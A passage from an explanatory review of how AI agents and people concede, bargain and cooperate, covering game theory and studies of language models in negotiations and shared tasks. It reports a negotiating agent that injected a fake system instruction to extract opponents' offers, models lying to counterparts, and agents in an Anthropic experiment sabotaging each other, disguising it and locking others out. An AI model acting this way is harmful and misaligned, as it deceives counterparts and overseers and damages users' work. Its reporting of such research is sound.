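That range fits the selfish calculation for imperfect copies given at the start. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a selfish player does better by cooperating if the two players make the same move more than 75 per cent of the time. Many of the models assumed instead that a partner who did not copy them would defect. If the partner copies with probability *q*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*q* and defecting has a payoff of 1, so the threshold falls to 50 per cent. In their written reasoning, the models mostly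 cited their own payoff and seldom the welfare of both players.

Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, treating the other player's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often when the score was 80 per cent and never when it was 100. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores by comparing how the models answered existing test questions. When the scores came from questions about moral choices or personality, the models achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than under CoopEval's mediation. When the scores came from a hard knowledge test, on which the models' answers differed widely, almost all of them defected.

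These scores are a weak basis for a concession, because the models' choices depended little on how the scores were produced. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude cooperated even when they were told in the prompt that a high score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded such scores, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Models also tended to overestimate similarity when they judged it themselves from another model's answers and explanations. A model that cooperates because of a high score will get no cooperation in return from a partner like GPT-5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score.

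## Bargaining: how fast to concede

An agent in the prisoner's dilemma can refuse every concession and still be sure of 1 point a round, but two bargainers who refuse every concession get nothing. If the buyer of Schelling's house opens at the seller's limit of $16,000 and the seller opens at the buyer's limit of $20,000, they must close a $4,000 gap before there can be a sale. Some concession is usually unavoidable, so an agent has to decide how much to concede and when. An agent that concedes too readily gives away surplus it could have kept, and one that concedes too slowly loses time and perhaps the deal.

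### Patience and the opening offer

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model shows how fast to concede when two players know everything about each other. They divide a surplus of 1 by taking turns proposing a split. After each proposal, the other player either accepts it or makes its own proposal in the next round. A share received one round later is worth δ₁ times as much to player 1 as the same share now, and δ₂ times as much to player 2.

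Let v₁ be what player 1 gets when it proposes, and v₂ what player 2 gets when it proposes. Player 1 has to offer just enough to stop player 2 from waiting for its own turn, which is δ₂v₂. Player 2 likewise has to offer δ₁v₁. Roldán (2017), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, writes this as two equations:

1 − v₁ = δ₂v₂ and 1 − v₂ = δ₁v₁.

Solving them gives the first proposer's share:

v₁ = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

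With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, if it proposes first, and player 2 gets 0.29. If player 2 proposes first, it gets 0.36 and player 1 gets 0.64. Going first helps, but patience helps more here, so player 1 gets the larger share in either order. When offers follow each other faster, so that δ₁ = 0.99 and δ₂ = 0.98, player 1 gets about 0.67 if it goes first and 0.66 if it goes second.

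In this model, player 1 makes its whole concession in the opening offer, and player 2 accepts because it would gain nothing by refusing. Gradual concession makes sense only if the players are unsure of something, such as each other's patience, limits or determination.

### Whose turn it is to move

The step-by-step procedure that Rosenschein and Zlotkin studied leaves open which side should concede next. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed a rule for this in 1930. Each side works out what it would lose by accepting the other's current offer, as a fraction of what it would lose if the talks failed:

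(own demand − other side's offer)/(own demand − payoff if talks fail).

The side that would lose the smaller fraction of its demand by accepting the other's offer concedes. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points and get nothing if they fail to agree. A demands 80, which leaves 20 for B. B demands 60, which leaves 40 for A. Accepting would take A from 80 to 40, a loss of one half, and B from 60 to 20, a loss of two thirds, so A concedes. A should lower its demand just enough to make B's fraction the smaller one, which means going slightly below 60. At 59, A would lose 32.2 per cent by accepting and B 31.7 per cent, so B concedes next. They continue until they meet at 50 each.

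A better fallback reduces the pressure to concede. If A could get 20 points elsewhere, its starting fraction would be 40/60, the same as B's, and the process would end with 60 points for A and 40 for B.

The rule requires both sides to know each other's payoffs and to follow it. If B stays at 60 when it is B's turn to concede, A can take 40 or risk getting nothing. If A maximises immediate utility and believes B will never move, it takes the 40.

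### A reputation for never yielding

B's refusal works only if A believes it. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) uses a model to show how even a slight chance that a bargainer is obstinate can be enough. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that good and rejects everything else. Schelling's house buyer becomes one by making the bet, and a program whose owner has fixed its demand in advance is another.

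A flexible bargainer can imitate an obstinate one by making the same demand and sticking to it. If it makes a different offer, it reveals that it is flexible, and when offers come in quick succession, it then does best to concede almost at once. Two flexible bargainers therefore enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to concede.

The following example uses the formulas in Levin (2006), *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of notes on the model. Suppose each side demands 60 per cent of the surplus, each has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate, and any payoff loses 10 per cent of its value with each week of delay. A bargainer that gives in gets 40 per cent now, so it loses 4 percentage points for each week it waits. If the other side gives in first, the bargainer gets 60 per cent, a gain of 20 points. Waiting is as good as yielding when the other side yields at a rate of 20 per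 cent a week (4/20). In equilibrium both sides yield at this rate, and anyone still holding out after 15 weeks is certain to be obstinate.

A flexible bargainer's best reply is to imitate an obstinate one, but when both sides do this, delay destroys a fifth of the surplus. Each then expects only 40 per cent of the original surplus, no more than it would get by conceding on the first day. An even split would have given each side 50 per cent.

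When one player is weaker, the other gains. If player 1 loses 20 per cent a week by waiting, twice as much as player 2, it has to give in immediately with a probability of 78 per cent. Player 2 then expects about 55 per cent of the surplus, and player 1 still expects 40 per cent. Demanding more also weakens a player. If both are equally patient but player 1 demands 70 per cent and player 2 demands 60, player 1 has to give in immediately about half the time, because it has to hold out longer to convince player 2 that it won't concede.

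Obstinacy remains just as important as it becomes rarer. In the example with unequal patience, reducing the chance of obstinacy from 5 to 1 per cent raises the probability of immediate surrender from 78 to 90 per cent. Abreu and Gul proved that delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero. In that limit, players who can choose from a wide enough range of demands to imitate divide the surplus in inverse proportion to their impatience. Players with discount rates of 20 and 10 per cent get one third and two thirds respectively, the same division that Rubinstein's model approaches as offers become more frequent.

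Agents in this model benefit from a reputation for refusing, whereas in the donation game they earned a good record by helping. This reputation forms within a single negotiation, so an agent can benefit from seeming stubborn even if it never meets the other side again.

### Haggling with private limits

Abreu and Gul's bargainers know how large the surplus is, but a buyer and a seller usually don't know each other's limits, or even whether any price would suit both. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies language models in this position.

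Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and the two took turns for up to ten rounds. The agents made binding offers with one command and sent messages with another, so the researchers could read every concession from the record without interpreting the conversation. Five models from 2025 each played both roles against every model, including themselves, which made 25 pairings. Each pairing covered the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The results below cover only the 400 items for which a deal could benefit both sides, and the shares are averages over completed deals.

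| Model | Buyer's share | Buyer's deal rate | Seller's share | Seller's deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 47.2% | 98% | 77.0% | 96% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 44.9% | 97% | 72.6% | 92% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 34.1% | 94% | 57.7% | 95% |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 35.1% | 94% | 49.6% | 92% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 24.3% | 86% | 57.6% | 95% |

o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, won the largest share and made the most deals in each role, although a hard bargainer might be expected to lose more deals in exchange for better terms. As a seller, it opened at 3.04 times its minimum price on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55 per cent of the remaining distance to its minimum in each round. On these averages, an o3 seller with a minimum of $100 would open at $304 and drop to about $192 in one step, which is roughly where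 the others began. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model, at 47 per cent a round.

Bergemann and colleagues interpret the seller's pattern as price discrimination, which means charging each customer the most they will pay. A seller that starts high and lowers its price in steps can learn how hard each buyer resists. o3 took 88 per cent of the surplus when it sold to Gemini Flash, but only 68 per cent when it sold to another o3.

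Gemini Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It conceded 67 per cent of its remaining room each round, and its negotiations were the shortest, at 5.7 rounds on average. It also had the lowest deal rate and got the smallest share. A buyer that raises its offer quickly shows the seller that it can pay more, which would explain the small share. The low deal rate is more surprising. Perhaps a buyer that concedes this fast runs out of room early and leaves.

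Conceding quickly did no such harm to sellers, as o3's results show. The study also tested only five models, so it cannot separate the effect of concession speed from the other differences between Gemini Flash and o3. All the models were prompted with the same negotiating advice, which included opening aggressively and making progressively smaller concessions. The tournament therefore compares how well the models carried out one approach more than it compares different approaches.

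Sellers that conceded slowly lost some deals. Gemini Pro conceded the slowest, at 43 per cent a round, and closed the fewest deals. But it lost only about four more deals in every hundred than o3 did, and its share multiplied by its deal rate comes to 67 per cent of the available surplus, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-4.1, which closed more deals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) likewise found that statistical agents earned the most in a multi-player bargaining game by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected; a player can still reach a deal after a rejection if there is time for another offer.

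How well models adjust to their partners is less clear. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models and found that the models opened at the extremes of the possible range regardless of how strong their position was. An extreme opening may work for a seller whose buyer has no alternative, but it may fail if the buyer can go elsewhere.

Pressure also led some sellers to accept a loss when refusing the deal would have cost them nothing. In the 200 cases where no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 for less than its minimum 11.5 per cent of the time, and Gemini Flash did so 9.5 per cent of the time. As a buyer, o3 almost never paid more than its maximum.

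### Training a model to hold out or to close

Bergemann and colleagues then tried to train two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, to bargain better. They first trained the models to imitate selected negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then used reinforcement learning to adjust them based on the results of bargaining against GPT-4.1.

After imitation training, the models held out for better terms. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B buyer's share of the surplus rose from 22 to 41 per cent. The 14B seller also gained a larger share, but its deal rate fell from 97 to 49 per cent. Reinforcement learning reversed most of these changes. The seller's deal rate recovered to 99 per cent, and the buyer's share fell back to 20 per cent.

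Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward. The model earned its share of the surplus for a deal within its limit, and nothing for walking away or for a deal that broke the limit. Agreeing to bad terms therefore left it no worse off than walking away. The 8B seller's mistakes fit this explanation. When no deal could suit both sides, it still made one in 4 per cent of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, 0.5 per cent after imitation and 4 per cent again after reinforcement learning.

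For the 14B seller, closing more deals was the better policy. When it held out, it closed half of the possible deals and got no more than about 68 per cent of the surplus in them, or about a third overall. The more accommodating version closed nearly all of them at 40 per cent. The 8B buyer's results are harder to explain. After imitation it closed 70 per cent of possible deals at 41 per cent of the surplus, an average of 28 per cent. After reinforcement learning it would have averaged only 20 per cent even if it had closed every deal. The missing penalty can explain why a model becomes too eager to agree, but not why training lowered the average share it was meant to raise.

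Earlier systems had the opposite fault and conceded too little. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined the usual training method of the time, in which an agent first imitated negotiations between people, then practised against a fixed copy of itself. About 80 per cent of the human negotiations had ended in agreement, so the copy agreed to almost anything, and the agent learned to demand without conceding. People who negotiated with such an agent often walked away.

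The researchers tried two remedies in a game where two players divide books, hats and balls, and each can earn up to 10 points. One was a "fair" reward, a form of inequity aversion in which the agent lost three quarters of a point for every point of difference between the players. A 10 to 0 split in its favour was worth 2.5 to this agent, and an even split of 5 each was worth 5. The other was to practise against a tougher partner. Both sides got nothing if they had not agreed after 20 messages, so an agent whose partner refused to yield could learn that holding out would leave it with nothing. Nearly 100 people then negotiated with each of six agents. The averages count a failed negotiation as zero.

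| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Imitator of people | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| **Selfish** | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| **Selfish** | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| **Fair** | Imitator of people | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| **Fair** | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| **Fair** | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The selfish and fair agents' own scores did not differ significantly, but the people negotiating with them did better against the fair agents. A designer who cared only about the agent's points therefore had no clear reason to prefer either reward. When Chawla and colleagues counted only completed deals, selfish agents earned more than fair ones (6.79 points against 6.28), but walkaways cancelled that advantage when all negotiations were counted.

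Although its reward counted only its own points, the selfish agent with a selfish practice partner learned to concede because refusing had repeatedly earned it nothing. In one negotiation, it valued the ball at 5, the book at 2 and each of three hats at 1, while the person wanted only the book, which was worth 10 to them. The agent gave up the book and one hat, and scored 7 to the person's 10. Giving up the book made good sense, since it lost the agent 2 points and gained the person 10, but giving up the hat lost the agent a point without helping the person.

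Negotiations over several items offer many chances to trade concessions. Each side can give way on what matters more to the other and get something in return within the same deal, so neither has to rely on a later meeting.

The two selfish agents that had practised against gentler partners did well against fair agents by exploiting them. When they met partners as uncompromising as themselves, they often reached the message limit and scored very little.

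### Warmth, dominance and one-off deals

The models in the Yale tournament had no record of their earlier negotiations, and each person in the 2023 experiment negotiated only once. Vaccaro and colleagues, who ran a much larger competition at MIT, state that all its negotiations were one-off too. Negotiators could not build a reputation for fairness under these conditions, so the results show how conceding affects the present deal but not whether it would lead to better treatment in the next one.

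*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents conducted 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, they bargained over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of a chair. A language model rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs) and separately for dominance (assertiveness in pursuing the agent's own interests).

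Warm agents earned more than cold ones when failed negotiations were counted, because they reached more deals. But in the rental and job contracts they concluded, they earned fewer points than colder agents. Dominant agents got more from each deal but reached fewer deals. In the chair negotiations, the better terms outweighed the lost deals, so dominant agents earned more overall than less dominant ones.

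These are associations between the wording of prompts and results, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. A warm tone is not itself a concession, since an agent can politely ask for a great deal. This helps to reconcile the competition with the Yale tournament, where the seller with the highest opening demands closed the most deals. Bergemann and colleagues measured the offers, while Vaccaro and colleagues measured the style of the instructions.

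MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries that illustrate the difference. The prompt for "The Art of the Deal" called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it also struggled to claim much value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above everything else, then use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well at both reaching agreements and claiming value.

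Warmth probably matters most when the other side has good alternatives to a deal. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other is cold. This agrees with Zeuthen's rule, under which a bargainer with a poor fallback concedes sooner.

Another successful entry, "Inject+Voss", largely avoided having to decide when to concede. It sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from first to last. Many complied, and the agent could then hold out for terms close to their limit. An agent that reveals its limit loses the benefit of conceding slowly, however well it has planned its offers. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left on its counterparts.

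An agent can also get good terms and leave a good impression. The competition's overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its priorities, its walkaway point and the other side's likely aims before each negotiation, and kept this reasoning hidden. It earned the most points in negotiations over several issues and left the second-best impression. The ranking rewarded agents for the impression they made, which gave entrants a reason to be pleasant that a one-off deal normally would not.

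Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined conduct more closely with *PieArena*, a benchmark built from cases that business schools use to teach negotiation. Thirteen models negotiated with one another in matches of up to six rounds. GPT-5 ranked first overall and reached a deal in 96.1 per cent of its negotiations. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest deal rate, at 96.5 per cent, and ERNIE 4.5 the lowest, at 78.9. As in the Yale tournament, the strongest bargainer was also among the most likely to reach agreement.

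In some cases, the two sides could increase their joint gain by trading concessions on one issue for concessions on another. When two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer, GPT-5 pairs achieved 96 per cent of the possible joint gain and Claude Opus 4.5 pairs 80 per cent. Zhu, Cui and colleagues then added a module that tracked what the other side seemed to want and another that planned each round. The Claude pairs rose to 90 per cent and the GPT-5 pairs, which had little room to improve, to 97. Weaker negotiators had evidently been missing concessions that would have helped the other side more than they hurt their own.

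The researchers also had language models judge the transcripts. Agents that lied more than their opponents took a slightly larger share of the surplus. Lying was often more common in negotiations over price alone, where claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate, for example, was 50 per cent in these negotiations and 23 per cent in those over several issues.

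Each agent also received a reputation score based on its behavior in the transcript. Average scores ran from the mid-0.5s to about 0.65, and an agent that scored 0.1 higher than its opponent took a share about 2.3 percentage points smaller. Later opponents never saw these scores, so an agent that accepted less and scored higher could not benefit from that score in later games.

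## Experiments with people facing machines

An agent that concedes to a person relies on that person to give something back. People often return a stranger's favour even when they can't be rewarded for it in a later round. Whether they do the same for a machine depends mainly on how long the game lasts, what they know about their partner, and whether the two can talk.

### A single encounter

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with almost 2,000 people from an online labour market. The games were one-shot, and players knew whether their partner was an anonymous person or an AI system. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. At 2 cents a point, sharing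 costs the second player 60 cents and gives the first $1.40. Sharing is therefore a concession, and the first player has no chance to repay it because the game is played only once.

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated this game and a prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, for similar stakes. The table shows how often people cooperated.

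| | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, first player** | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| **Trust game, second player** | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The Americans trusted the AI about as much as they trusted people. Among second players, 83 per cent expected the AI to cooperate and 79 per cent expected a person to. They were also not defecting just to beat the machine, since in a stag hunt, where defecting on a cooperator would have lowered their own payoff, they cooperated about as often with the AI as with people. They exploited the AI when doing so raised their own payoff, and felt less guilty afterwards than when they exploited a person. In another game, the partner first took a risk that could only benefit the participant, who then chose between $1 each and $2 for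 themselves. The even split was chosen by 43 per cent of participants with a human partner and 22 per cent with an AI partner.

These rates determine whether a machine playing first would gain by trusting. Against the American second players, it would average about 24 points by trusting, less than the 30 it would get by stopping. If they treated it as they treated people, it would average about 53. Against the Japanese players, it would average 39, so trusting would be worthwhile even if they knew it was a machine.

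The Japanese players reported much more guilt about exploiting an AI than the Americans (2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6). They shared with the AI less often, but the difference was not statistically significant, although a sample this size could easily miss a modest difference. The Japanese data come from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the "AI" in both countries simply cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

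Language models can do more to influence a partner because they can talk. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), people exchanged messages with a model before choosing in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. One version of the model was instructed to care about the other player's feelings and payoff, and to help instead of competing. Another was selfish. Neither overcame the "machine penalty", the drop in cooperation when the partner is a machine, but a version that acted fairly did. If this result holds up, making an agent as kind as possible is not the best way to get people to cooperate with it.

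### Longer games and short messages

In a repeated game, a person who exploits a machine may lose its cooperation later. In 2018, Jacob Crandall and colleagues looked for an algorithm that could establish cooperation with unfamiliar partners in such games. They compared 25 algorithms in a large set of two-player games lasting 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in other games. Many learning algorithms took thousands of rounds to start cooperating, if they ever did. Only S++ was among the best on all six measures at every game length, and it usually took few rounds to establish cooperation.

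S++ computes a set of strategies, called experts, from the game's payoffs. Some follow a plan for both players, such as cooperating throughout or taking turns. Others offer the same plans but punish a partner that profits by departing from them. The set also includes an ordinary reinforcement learner and a strategy that secures the highest guaranteed payoff.

S++ chooses among them using an *aspiration level*, the payoff per round that counts as good enough. It rules out experts that could not reach this level, picks one of the rest and follows it for several rounds. It then moves the level towards the payoff it received and chooses again. In the prisoner's dilemma the level starts at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so S++ begins by aiming for cooperation, and the level falls only after S++ earns less than 3.

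The punishing experts stop once the partner has lost points by defecting. If a partner defects on S++ and keeps defecting while S++ retaliates, then after two rounds of punishment the partner has 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, instead of the 9 it would have earned by keeping to the plan. S++ then returns to its offer. This is more forgiving than grim trigger but also removes the gain from defecting.

S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but it reached the cooperative outcome with people in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds across four games. People did not cooperate consistently with each other either. Crandall and colleagues therefore added messages and called the new version S#. At the start of each round, S# could send phrases from a fixed list to propose a plan, threaten punishment, praise the partner or announce forgiveness. It also favoured experts that fitted the partner's proposals, but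 gave less weight to proposals from a partner that kept breaking its word.

The team ran three studies in which 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last study, which used three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and S# and between pairs of people. The messages were not binding, but those from S# described what it was about to do, so a person could check them against its moves. People, by contrast, often broke their promises or abandoned cooperation that was already working, and those who abandoned it almost always earned less as a result.

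However, the screen hid the partner's identity, and many participants could not tell S# from a person. The result shows how people respond to S#'s conduct and messages, but not how they would respond if they knew it was a machine.

### What disclosure changes

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, studied how people cooperate with S++, an algorithm that sends no messages. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for money. About half played S++ and the rest played another person. In each group, some participants were told correctly whether their partner was a person or a machine, and others were told the opposite.

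People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the algorithm S++ and 41 per cent with other people. But labelling a partner a "bot" lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not the label was true, which cancelled the algorithm's advantage. The label had no significant effect in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even among people whose partners had made the same moves, and the gap remained after 50 rounds. Telling another 190 people that participants do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference.

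This looks less like profitable exploitation than the one-shot results do. People who cooperated more with the bots tended to earn more, so those who withheld cooperation probably hurt themselves too. The aspiration level of S++ also fell further when people knew it was a machine, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) suggests that conversation can remove the penalty. In the experiment, 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, another followed with probability 0.8. With the payoffs used (37, 30, 17 and 0), grim trigger and tit-for-tat both deter defection once that probability reaches 0.35, so a selfish person who expected the model to reciprocate had ample reason to cooperate.

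Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds. One free-form conversation before each match raised this to 84 per cent, and a conversation before every round raised it to 85 per cent. Pairs of people who could talk before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people did with the model, though this gap was no longer clear in the last three matches.

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten matches, with or without chat, and played much like tit-for-tat. In the silent games, then, people often failed to reciprocate the machine's concessions. One conversation was probably enough because the model did what it said and rarely defected first, so later conversations had little to repair. The experiment had no silent games between people, so it is unclear whether chat removed a tendency to cooperate less with machines or no such tendency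 existed.

Talking also changed how people cooperated. When they could chat before every round, the most common strategy against another person was tit-for-tat, at 40 per cent. Against GPT-5.2, it was unconditional cooperation, also at 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent against a person. These figures are less certain than the cooperation rates, because someone who cooperates unconditionally and someone who reciprocates behave alike until their partner defects.

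Labels can still matter when the partner is a language model. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three 50-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and paid them by score. Participants believed they faced a person in one game, a rule-based program in another and a language model in the third. All three opponents were GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score. The label significantly affected most of the cooperative behaviour the researchers measured, although 30 people is a small sample.

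### Extortion and generosity

A machine can also use extortion to get a person to cooperate without sharing the gains equally. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested two extortionate programs and two generous ones on 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one program. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, gives the payoffs as 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents. The students knew only that they had an opponent for many rounds, not that it was a program.

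The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, as the theory requires, but averaged only 19 to 21 cents a round, while the generous programs averaged about 24. The students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with extortionate programs and 68 per cent with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

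Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and lowered the program's payoff by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the reduced cooperation as punishment that people were willing to pay for. More than half the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that students in the earlier experiment had lacked time to learn and had reacted as they would to a person. They split 256 students in China into eight groups of 32. The groups differed in whether they played the stronger extortioner or the stronger generous program, whether the game lasted about 60 or 500 rounds, and whether students knew that their fixed opponent was a computer program. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and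 0 points, converted into cash.

Extortion earned more than generosity only in the condition that combined 500 rounds with disclosure. The scores below are per-round averages from that condition. The students' own scores come from an earlier version of the paper, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015), *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*.

| Program | Program's score | Student's score | Student's cooperation |
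|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortionate** | 2.94 | 1.70 | 68% |
| **Generous** | 2.26 | 2.75 | 65% |

Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from steady mutual cooperation. When students knew they were playing a machine but played only 60 rounds, the extortionate and generous programs earned about the same. When students didn't know, the generous program earned more in both short and long games, and the extortionate program did worse in the long games because students cooperated with it less and less. The experiments therefore agree where their conditions match. People learned to accept an unequal share only when they played many rounds and knew their opponent was a machine.

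Disclosure plausibly mattered for two reasons. People may resent unfairness less when no person is responsible for it. They may also have realised that refusing was pointless, since a human opponent might give way, as Press and Dyson noted, but a fixed program cannot. The phrase "fixed computer program" told participants both that their opponent was a machine and that it would not change, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. If the second is right, people might hold out against an agent that visibly adapts, even when they know it is a machine.

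Extortion also scored higher partly because the generous program scored poorly. Students defected against the generous program about a third of the time despite its concessions, although they would have earned more, 3 points a round, by always cooperating. The program was designed so that it lost about three points for each point students lost by defecting.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that participants tried to take more than an equal share but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, the attempts ended cooperation.

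### From people to other agents

Some experiments compare people and machines without mixing them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by Crystal Qian and colleagues, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of every colour and, for most colours, knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and either of the others could accept. Players received a $4 fee plus the value they gained, and took home about $12 on average. The researchers then replayed the games with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or statistical agents that updated their estimates of the others' values after every response.

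The statistical agents earned the most, reaching 74 per cent of the best possible total in the simplest version. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini did worse. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested. The language models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have produced a net loss. The statistical agents asked for more chips than they gave. These are 2024 models, but the comparison shows that agents with similar earnings can differ greatly in how readily they concede. Since no person traded with a machine, it cannot show whether people would have exploited the models' generous offers.

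Machines can also do better with each other than with people. In studies by Crandall and colleagues, pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people or mixed pairs of a person and S#. Pairs of S++ cooperated without messages about as often as pairs of people who could send messages. Simulations by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also suggest this, since the aspiration level of S++ stayed much higher when it played other bots. But the machines in each pairing were copies of one algorithm, designed to keep cooperating once they had started.

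*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning algorithms in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms tended to cooperate less than people, especially when cooperation was risky, and often used different strategies. According to Anwar and Georgalos's account of the results, the algorithms seldom used grim trigger and often used win-stay, lose-shift or a related cycle that people hardly ever play.

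The arithmetic of the fixed programs carries over most safely from people to agents. The extortioner's score stayed close to its predicted relation with the student's score, and that relation is the same whoever the partner is. How often the partner cooperates may differ, however, because an agent need not feel guilt about exploiting a machine or resentment at being exploited by one. The reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested also refused to give in to extortion, but one model's written reasoning shows a single-round calculation, whereas the German students cited equality.

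The same model may also treat people and agents differently. GPT-5.2 almost always opened with cooperation in its games with people, but GPT-5.2 agents broke promises to one another in Shi and colleagues' diner's dilemma. The games and instructions differed, so the type of partner may not explain the change in behavior. Still, the model's cooperation with people would have been a poor predictor of how it treated other agents.

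## Agents in shared workplaces and markets

In most of the experiments so far, the players chose from a short list of moves with known payoffs. An agent at work has an instruction from a user instead of such a list, and it may not know that other agents are present. When it concedes, the loss often falls on the user or on a customer who had no part in the exchange. These settings are closer to real use, but they make it harder to tell whether an agent has conceded anything.

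### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict that the company, which develops the Claude models, set up after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None of them knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times for each model it tested.

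Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although the others were only following their own instructions. They began to sabotage each other's work, and some disguised what they were doing. The runs ended in one of four ways:

| Ending | What happened | What it left the agents with |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | One could finish, and the others lost both the task and their access |
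| Withdrawal | All but one refused to go on | One could finish, and the others lost the task but avoided further conflict |
| Truce | All agreed on a way to stop | Either everyone stood down or one finished with the others' consent |
| No settlement | The conflict outlasted the run | Nobody had a secure result |

Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98 per cent of the time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or did not end. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

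The 98 per cent figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved because it counts only final outcomes. In some runs, one agent first ended the conflict by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. An agent that negotiates after locking the others out has a much stronger position than one that never fought. Anthropic suspects that the models differ in how consistently they consider the other agents' goals, but it did not isolate this ability.

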